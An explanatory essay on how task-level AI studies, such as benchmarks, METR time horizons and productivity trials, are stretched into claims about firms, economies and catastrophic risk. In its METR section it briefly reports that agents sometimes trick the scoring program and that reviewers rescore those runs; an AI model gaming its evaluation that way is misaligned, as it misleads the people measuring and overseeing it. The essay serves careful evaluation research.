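# Level-of-analysis errors in AI research: when results about tasks are used to support claims about firms, economies and catastrophic risk

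## What task-level studies measure and what system-level claims assert

A level-of-analysis error happens when someone measures one kind of unit and draws a conclusion about another, usually a larger whole that contains it. In AI research, the measured unit is typically a task. For example, someone might find that a tool halves the time a programmer needs to fix a bug and conclude that the programmer's firm will double its output. The finding may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If bug-fixing takes up a fifth of the programmer's week, the tool frees a tenth of the week. If the programmer spends that time on the same mix of work as before, output rises by about 11 percent (1/0.9). It rises by less if some of the freed time goes unused, and perhaps not at all if finished fixes have to wait for the one colleague who approves releases.

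Claims about danger often draw a conclusion about a whole system from results on individual tasks. For example, people argue that a product is safe because the model it contains refuses harmful requests in a test, or that a biological attack has become more likely because a model answers hard questions about viruses. The test results come from task-level studies, whose unit of measurement is one task, or one person or model doing one task. The conclusions are system-level claims, which concern a whole made of many interacting parts, such as a firm, a market, a research programme or a society's exposure to risk. A bridging assumption is a premise needed to get from a task-level result to a system-level claim. The inference can be sound if its bridging assumptions are true, but people seldom write them down.

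### What each kind of study estimates

In a randomised controlled trial of AI, researchers randomly choose which participants get access to the tool, then compare the two groups' results. Y(1) is what a person would achieve with access, and Y(0) is what the same person would achieve without it. The trial estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between their averages is an unbiased estimate of this effect.

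*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, distinguishes the effect of offering people a tool, called the intent-to-treat effect, from the effect on those who use it. Suppose 60 percent of the programmers in a trial use the tool and it saves them 20 minutes per bug. If the offer does nothing for the others, the intent-to-treat effect is 12 minutes per bug. Both figures are correct, but a manager who wants to know the effect of buying licences needs the 12-minute figure, because some programmers won't use the tool.

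Uplift is the difference AI access makes to what people achieve, compared with the same or similar people without it. An uplift study tries to measure that difference, and the better ones are randomised trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the UK AI Safety Institute has used the word for help that AI might give to bad actors, the research organisation RAND for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes an improvement. The measured difference can also be zero or negative.

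A capability evaluation usually involves no human user. Testers give a model a set of specified tasks and score its answers. A benchmark is an evaluation in which the set is fixed and the scoring standardised. The result estimates the model's success rate on that set, not how access to the model changes a person's work, which depends on what they ask, which answers they believe and what they could have done without it.

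Red teaming is a deliberate search by testers for harmful or unwanted behaviour. A successful search shows that the model can be made to produce such behaviour with a given amount of effort and access. The proportion of attacks that succeeded is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will meet the behaviour. If the testers find nothing, the model may still be capable of it.

### Two ladders

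Economic claims about AI extend results from tasks to workers, then to firms and the economy. Allas's *AI and productivity*, an essay on why measured gains fade, divides this progression into seven levels (task, individual, team, function, firm, market, economy) and identifies a loss at each step. Workers absorb the saved time as slack, and teams keep their old roles. A function's gains are too small and scattered to change its headcount, and the firm leaves its budgets where they were. Customers are slow to switch to the better firm, and activity across the economy shifts towards sectors where productivity grows slowly. Allas calls this the "ladder of leakage". It is a useful checklist, but the metaphor assumes without evidence that gains can only be lost between levels. A firm that reorganises around a tool might gain more than the sum of its workers' savings.

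Safety claims involve a different set of levels, from lowest to highest: model, user, deployed system and society. The deployed system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as filters, tools, other models and human reviewers. Capability evaluations test the model, uplift trials measure effects on the user, and red teams test either the bare model or the deployed system. Claims about catastrophic risk are about society, and nobody can run a trial at that level.

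### Composition

The oldest name for a faulty inference from a lower level to a higher one is the fallacy of composition: inferring that a whole has a property because each part has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team that may be poor even though every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together.

Some arguments from parts to whole are legitimate, depending on the property involved. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, reports a proposal by the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst that a property transfers only if it is absolute (like "square") rather than relative (like "heavy"), and only if the whole has no internal structure. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, yet they sort the AI cases rather well. Minutes saved on unrelated bugs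 can be added up. "Productive" and "safe" are relative to a purpose and a setting, and firms and software systems have internal structure, so neither condition is met.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a small experiment in which no test of a single AI agent could have predicted how often a group of agents would approve credit. Four agents with fixed roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager, consumer advocate) judged 5,760 invented credit applications. In one arrangement, they spoke in turn and the last one decided, and the experimenters ran all 24 possible orders. With a small model playing every role, the approval rate ranged from 67 percent to above 95 percent depending only on the order in which the same agents spoke. When the agents voted independently, order had no effect.

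The paper's title claims that safety depends on the arrangement and "not on model scale or alignment", which is more than its data support. Under parallel voting, the small model approved about 98 percent of applicants, good risks and bad alike, while a larger one still told them apart. Safety therefore depends partly on the models, though not on them alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for behaviour that emerges between agents, even after each agent has passed its own evaluation.

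Judging a system by one of its components can also overstate the system's risk. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark's conclusion that current models are unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70 percent at spotting hazards. Suppose a human researcher catches 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant catches 70 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the human alone, so adding the assistant makes the laboratory safer even though the assistant fails the benchmark's threshold.

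The 6 percent figure assumes that the human and the assistant miss hazards independently. If the assistant misses every hazard that the human misses, the joint figure stays at 20 percent. People also become less careful when a machine is checking too, and if this raises the human's own miss rate above two thirds, the pair does worse than the unaided human even when misses are independent. Radpour mentions this complacency but gives no measurement of it in laboratories, so the 6 percent illustrates how the parts combine and is not an estimate for any real laboratory.

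### When a relationship changes with the level

Two fallacies related to the fallacy of composition involve relationships between variables rather than a single property. The atomistic fallacy is to infer a relationship between groups from one found between individuals, for example by concluding that richer countries have less heart disease because richer people do. The ecological fallacy is the reverse inference, from groups to individuals.

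Robinson's (1950) *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* is the classic demonstration that a correlation across areas can differ from the correlation among individuals. It used 1930 United States census data for people aged ten and over. About 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 percent of the native-born, which is a weak positive correlation of 0.118. When Robinson correlated each area's percentage foreign-born with its percentage illiterate, the correlation was negative. The correlation between race and illiteracy kept its sign but was more than four times as large across areas as among individuals.

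| Unit of analysis | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| 9 census divisions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

The usual explanation for the reversal is that immigrants had settled mostly in states where few of the native-born were illiterate. The state percentages give the share of residents who were foreign-born and the share who were illiterate, but they don't determine how many residents were both.

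Robinson also gave the exact relation. Rearranged, it reads

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

where r is the correlation among all individuals, r_e the correlation between areas, and r_w the average correlation among individuals within an area. The two η terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. When clustering is weak, r_e carries little weight in the sum, so it can be large and of the opposite sign without moving r very much.

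Robinson was criticizing sociologists who used area data to study individuals, and his paper helped persuade many researchers to trust only individual data. But his equation makes it just as hard to infer the area correlation, r_e, from the individual correlation, r, as the reverse. Anyone who uses a task-level result to answer a question about firms faces this problem. States differed in literacy by more than their mix of residents can account for, so the state correlation was not a flawed estimate of the individual one, and questions about states have to be answered at the state level.

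In usage data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the relationship between the education level of prompts and task success changes direction with the level of analysis. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt, and whether the task had succeeded. Success fell as the education level of prompts rose across countries, but it increased with education level across American states. Across types of task, the success rate was 70 percent for tasks needing less than a high-school education and 66 percent for college-level ones.

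The reversal is weaker than Robinson's. The relationship across states was no longer statistically significant once the analysts controlled for income per head, the purposes people used Claude for and several other measures. It is safe to conclude only that the negative slope seen across countries did not reappear across states, not that educated states get better results. Anthropic suggests that the slope across countries may arise because people in more educated countries bring harder tasks. If so, the country figures reflect which tasks people choose, and reading them as evidence that schooling makes a person worse at using Claude would be an ecological fallacy.

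Health-services researchers, who study patients within clinics within regions, routinely advise keeping track of the level of analysis. In *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, Lengnick-Hall, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask investigators to state the level of everything they measure and then check that their conclusions are worded at the right level.

### Generalising is not the same as adding up

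A level error can occur even when a study's result has external validity, meaning that it holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the tool. The external validity of many AI trials is itself open to doubt, because they use short artificial tasks or volunteers who are unusually good with computers.

The philosopher David Hume distinguished hasty generalisation from the fallacy of composition when he criticised the argument that the universe, being like a machine, must have a designer. As Finocchiaro reconstructs it, Hume's first objection is that the argument generalises hastily, since many parts of the universe do not resemble machines, though some do. His second is that even if every part were machine-like, the whole might not be.

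The bug-fixing tool can fail in the same two ways. First, it may halve the time only for the easy bugs in the trial, which more trials with harder bugs and other programmers would reveal. Second, even if those trials showed that it halves the time for every bug in every firm, the release queue would remain, and none of the trials would have measured it. One could stretch external validity to cover this second failure by treating the firm's output as another outcome to generalise to, but the remedy would still differ. Repeating a task-level study on new tasks helps establish whether its result generalises. A claim about the whole system requires measuring that system or defending the bridging assumptions.

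The assumptions are easiest to see when the inference's implicit calculation is written out. Let τ be the effect of AI on one task in the trial, N the number of such tasks in the system, and v the value of one unit of improvement. The system-level claim is then that the total changes by N × v × τ. For a claim about misuse, N might be the number of people attempting some harm, τ the increase in each person's chance of success, and v the damage per success. This calculation depends on five assumptions. Of these, only the assumption that the system's tasks and population match those in the trial concerns external validity in the ordinary sense.

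- Same tasks: the effect τ holds for the work the system really does, including the long and badly specified jobs that researchers leave out because they are hard to score.
- Same value: a minute saved, or a question answered, is worth v wherever it occurs. Time saved on a report that nobody reads has almost no value, while an hour saved on the step that everyone is waiting for may be worth far more than the average.
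- No bottleneck: the whole improves with each task separately, so that no step which AI speeds up only a little limits the output of the entire process.
- No spillover: the effect on one person does not depend on how many others have the tool. Trials usually treat a few people while the rest of the world carries on as before, whereas system-level claims tend to be about everyone adopting at once.
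- Same population: the people who will use the tool resemble those in the trial, and there are as many of them as before. In misuse cases the second part deserves particular suspicion, because a tool that makes a harmful project easier may also attract people who would never have attempted it.

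## From a benchmark score to finished work

The "same tasks" assumption is weakest when the task-level result is a benchmark score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the best-known chart of AI progress, which plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. According to the article, researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep posting screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That follows only if models that pass tests can also finish jobs, which is a substantial further claim.

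### What a benchmark task leaves out

Suppose a programmer has to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. In a benchmark version of this job, someone has already located and described the problem, put the relevant code in a folder and written the tests that a correct fix must pass. The model changes the code, and a program runs the tests and records a pass or a fail. At the shop, much of the work is deciding what the task is. The programmer may have to find out from customer service what happened, discover that the accountants rely on the duplicate records, and persuade a colleague to approve the change.

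Benchmarks also tend to count every task equally, though some take up far more of a job than others. In Anthropic's usage data, people used Claude for only two of the nine tasks that make up data entry. But one of them, reading documents and entering what they contain, fills most of a data-entry worker's day, and Claude has a high success rate at it. For microbiologists, people used Claude for half the tasks, but not for hands-on laboratory research, which takes the most time. Counting tasks equally would make the microbiologist's job look more automated than the data-entry worker's.

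Evaluators have good reasons for these simplifications. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, and a self-contained task gives people and models the same starting information. But the resulting score measures performance on tidier work than most people do.

### The time horizon, step by step

METR, the nonprofit behind the chart, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

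1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
2. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program, and rescore them.
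3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80 percent.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two points give b ≈ 0.8. If the same curve held all the way up, GPT-5 would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken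 ones could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on choosing 50 percent.

A horizon of two hours measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

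The horizon has since grown a great deal. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

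The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set were eight hours or longer, and that METR had timed people on only five of those. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason the November update added much longer tasks. The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 changed less, dropping from 165 days to 131.

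*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On METR's tasks, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are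 tenfold increases.

### Whether messier work changes the trend

METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do an eight-hour working day. Its human testers start each task with about as much context as a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

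METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects, and it uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed each bug. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's work, reports that maintainers, who decide whether a project accepts a proposed change, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If a model passes 80 percent of such tests and maintainers would accept half of what passes, it has produced acceptable work on 40 percent of the tasks. The rejected changes aren't necessarily wasted, since a maintainer can ask for revisions, but then somebody has to read the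 code and explain what is wrong with it.

METR's November update included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, but they show that a model can complete a week's worth of checkable work and still fail at something its evaluators do routinely.

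It is less clear whether messiness also slows the trend. If it only lowers performance, models will reach any given standard later but keep improving at the same rate. METR compared domains and found similar exponential growth from different starting points, which favours this view. But some of the recent speed-up may be specific to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers.

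In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest case that real work follows a different curve than benchmark tasks do. Naam compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style time horizons for the same models. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

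The exact ratios deserve little weight because the METR-style figures are estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Slow growth over four months at one company is suggestive, but staff may give a better model harder work, which would make its success rate rise more slowly than its ability.

### When users choose the tasks

This kind of selection also complicates Anthropic's attempt to measure a task horizon from real use. Claude judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would need for it. Among API calls, which are requests sent to the model by a customer's software, success fell from about 60 percent on tasks under an hour to about 45 percent on those over five hours. The fitted line crossed 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In chats, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours if the trend stayed linear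 that far. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation of models, was about two hours.

One reason for the gap between chats and API calls is that a chat user can split a long job into pieces, notice a mistake and ask again, while the API data contain only single exchanges. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and a model working together.

Users also choose which tasks to give a model, while METR assigns every model the same tasks. Suppose half of all ten-hour tasks suit a model, and it completes 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Its success rate would be 45 percent on a benchmark that covers them all. If users give it every suitable task but only a fifth of the unsuitable ones, they will see a success rate of 68 percent.

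API customers pick tasks they can automate, and chat users pick tasks that benefit from back-and-forth. Nobody has separated the effect of this selection from the effect of iteration, so the 19 hours can't be compared directly with METR's number. In this example, the benchmark's 45 percent is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to hand over all of its ten-hour tasks. Its staff would get 68 percent if they kept choosing which tasks to hand over.

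### Why an average score is not reliability

A model can score well on average and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the Google team required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent. All five solved every family at least once when given several chances, so they had the ability but didn't apply it every time.

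These percentages don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The team kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and 73 percent of the remaining errors were in visual perception. The distinction between succeeding on average and succeeding every time does apply to other evaluations, including biology benchmarks and safety tests.

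That difference grows when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the job. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. To finish 90 percent of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.8 percent of steps right.

Error recovery greatly changes the result. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step goes permanently wrong falls from 2 percent to 2 percent × (1 − r). An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten finishes 90 percent of the jobs, even if its first attempts are no better. The result depends just as much on the assumption that errors are independent. If all the errors fall in the 2 percent of jobs that the agent can't do at all, it finishes the other 98 percent.

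| Errors at an average of 98% per step | Jobs of 50 steps finished |
|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 36% |
| Independent, half repaired | 61% |
| Independent, nine in ten repaired | 90% |
| All in 2% of jobs | 98% |

METR's data suggest that errors do cluster by task. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate for every minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The reported figure was 25. Its success rate therefore fell more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate would imply, as it would if some tasks were much harder for the model than others of the same length. GPT-5 also always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which is further evidence of clustering. Multiplying an average per-step reliability across the steps of a particular job can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance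 of completing it.

There is less evidence on how well agents recover from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Models have improved since, and a horizon of a working week would be hard to reach without repairing many mistakes along the way. But METR's tasks let an agent run a test to find out whether something is wrong. An agent that misunderstands what a client wants may get no such signal until it has delivered the work.

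### When a person uses the output

In many workplaces a person handles the model's output before anyone else sees it, and a better model doesn't guarantee a better result. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants worked without AI or with one of 13 models of varying size and age, and experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models do the work alone.

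The quality of the work models produced alone rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train them. Each tenfold increase added about half a point, and the best models averaged more than 6. Participants averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it, and the strength of the model they used had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. People improved on the drafts of weak models, but with the strongest models they handed in work that scored well below what the model produced alone.

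Money doesn't easily explain this, because a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay, and anyone with a top model could usually have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unedited. Merali concludes that participants made good drafts worse. Participants could also have received these grades if they asked the model for only part of the task and never saw a complete answer as good as the one it produced alone. Either way, a benchmark of the models' own output would have greatly overstated how much the newer models improved participants' work. OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's AI Productivity Index both use realistic professional tasks, but as Merali points out, they too grade the model's output by itself.

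People did work faster with better models, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. The experiment was also limited to a plain chat window and to tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, and participants had little reason to learn a new way of working. A firm could instead let the strongest models do such tasks alone and have people check only whether the result is usable. Merali did not test that arrangement, but the grades the models earned on their own suggest it could do better than the one in the experiment.

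### How benchmarks can understate use

A benchmark score can also underestimate what people will get out of a model. Part of the score depends on the software around the model, and evaluators have limited time to tune it. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Some of that is noise, but o3 scored significantly better in the old framework. A company that spends months building tools for its own work may get more from a model than METR does in a week or two.

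Long projects don't always require long horizons either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. If a firm can split a thousand-hour project this way, it needs only a model that can do the one-hour pieces. The firm must still work out how to divide the project and combine the results, which may be the hardest part.

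Benchmark-based forecasts have also been too cautious. Early in 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions made a month earlier looked much too conservative. When those predictions were made, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. By November, models had reached a horizon of about a working week.

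A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much more useful one is than another, since for a goal like a scientific breakthrough any success rate above zero could be transformative. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. In mathematics, a computer can check formal proofs and discard the failures with almost no effort. Repetition helps much less when a model fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of its two-hour tasks, or when an expert needs as long to check an answer as to produce one.

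## From time saved on a task to value produced by a worker

Randomised trials are closer to real work than benchmarks are, but a worker who saves time on a task doesn't necessarily produce more value. Most trials can't test whether the time saved leads to more value, because they stop measuring when the task ends.

### Early studies of writing and customer support

Extrapolations usually start from two studies of early chatbots. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email, in January and February 2023. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second task. They took 40 percent less time than the others, saving about 11 minutes out of 27, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated the quality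 of their work 18 percent higher. Most handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller effects in real jobs, because their tasks didn't require knowledge of a particular company or careful fact-checking.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents doing their actual jobs at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Across 5,172 agents, access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

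Both studies used models from the GPT-3 generation, so their numbers are mostly of historical interest. The support study still has the advantage that customers decide what an agent works on and another customer is normally waiting, so time saved on one issue goes to more of the same work. Most professionals have more choice about what to do next. Even in the favourable case of customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that data from one firm could not show how AI would affect total employment or wages.

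### METR's developer trial

METR got a very different result with experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

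Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts. On average, the people they asked had not expected such a slowdown.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time per task |
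|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about whether AI made the tasks shorter, and doing the tasks barely changed their minds.

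Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were overoptimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less room for improvement. The other three were the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and its lack of access to things the developers knew but had never written down. The trial was too small to show how much each contributed, and the researchers thought its result was compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar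 code.

One strength of the trial is that developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews), and found gains of 14 to 51 percent. Developers can produce more of any of these without getting more done. In METR's trial, developers using AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. If they also took 19 percent longer, they wrote roughly 24 percent more lines per hour worked (1.47/1.19). Researchers counting lines would therefore have reported a productivity gain where METR measured a loss.

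### When people won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and more developers. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the design, as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and with AI they needed 18 percent less time per task (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent). The 47 new developers needed 4 percent less (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up.

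A more serious problem was that many tasks never entered the trial. In a METR survey, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, because random assignment might rule out using AI. Other developers declined to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

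If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has eight small tasks that take two hours each by hand and two large tasks that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5 percent of the time on the small tasks and cuts each large task to two hours. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66 percent. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5 percent.

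METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding tasks back would not bias the estimates. The first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. Still, a developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI instead of 20 without it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AI to save no time.

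The second trial had other faults, and it is harder to tell whether they biased its result upward or downward. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and then struggled to say how long either had taken. Others dropped tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that group.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those randomly assigned to Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. A fixed task stops people from holding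 work back, but it also removes their choice of what to work on, which is one of the main things AI changes about a job.

### Three measures of uplift

If the developer with the 20-hour task would never have done it by hand, AI didn't save them 18 hours. In May 2026, METR proposed three measures of uplift to deal with this problem. The measures depend on a distinction between old tasks, which a person would do on a typical day without AI, and new tasks, which the same person does on a typical day with AI available, including any they still do by hand.

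- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value the person produces in a day with AI, divided by the value they produced in a day without it.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, put this into symbols. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the time a task takes before and after AI, let x⁰ and x¹ be how many of that task the person does, and let u be the value of all their work. Summing over every kind of task,

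uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

Under certain assumptions, the three always fall in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests. Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each a day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33 percent. The new tasks take eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50 percent.

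How much value rises depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an increase of 41 percent.

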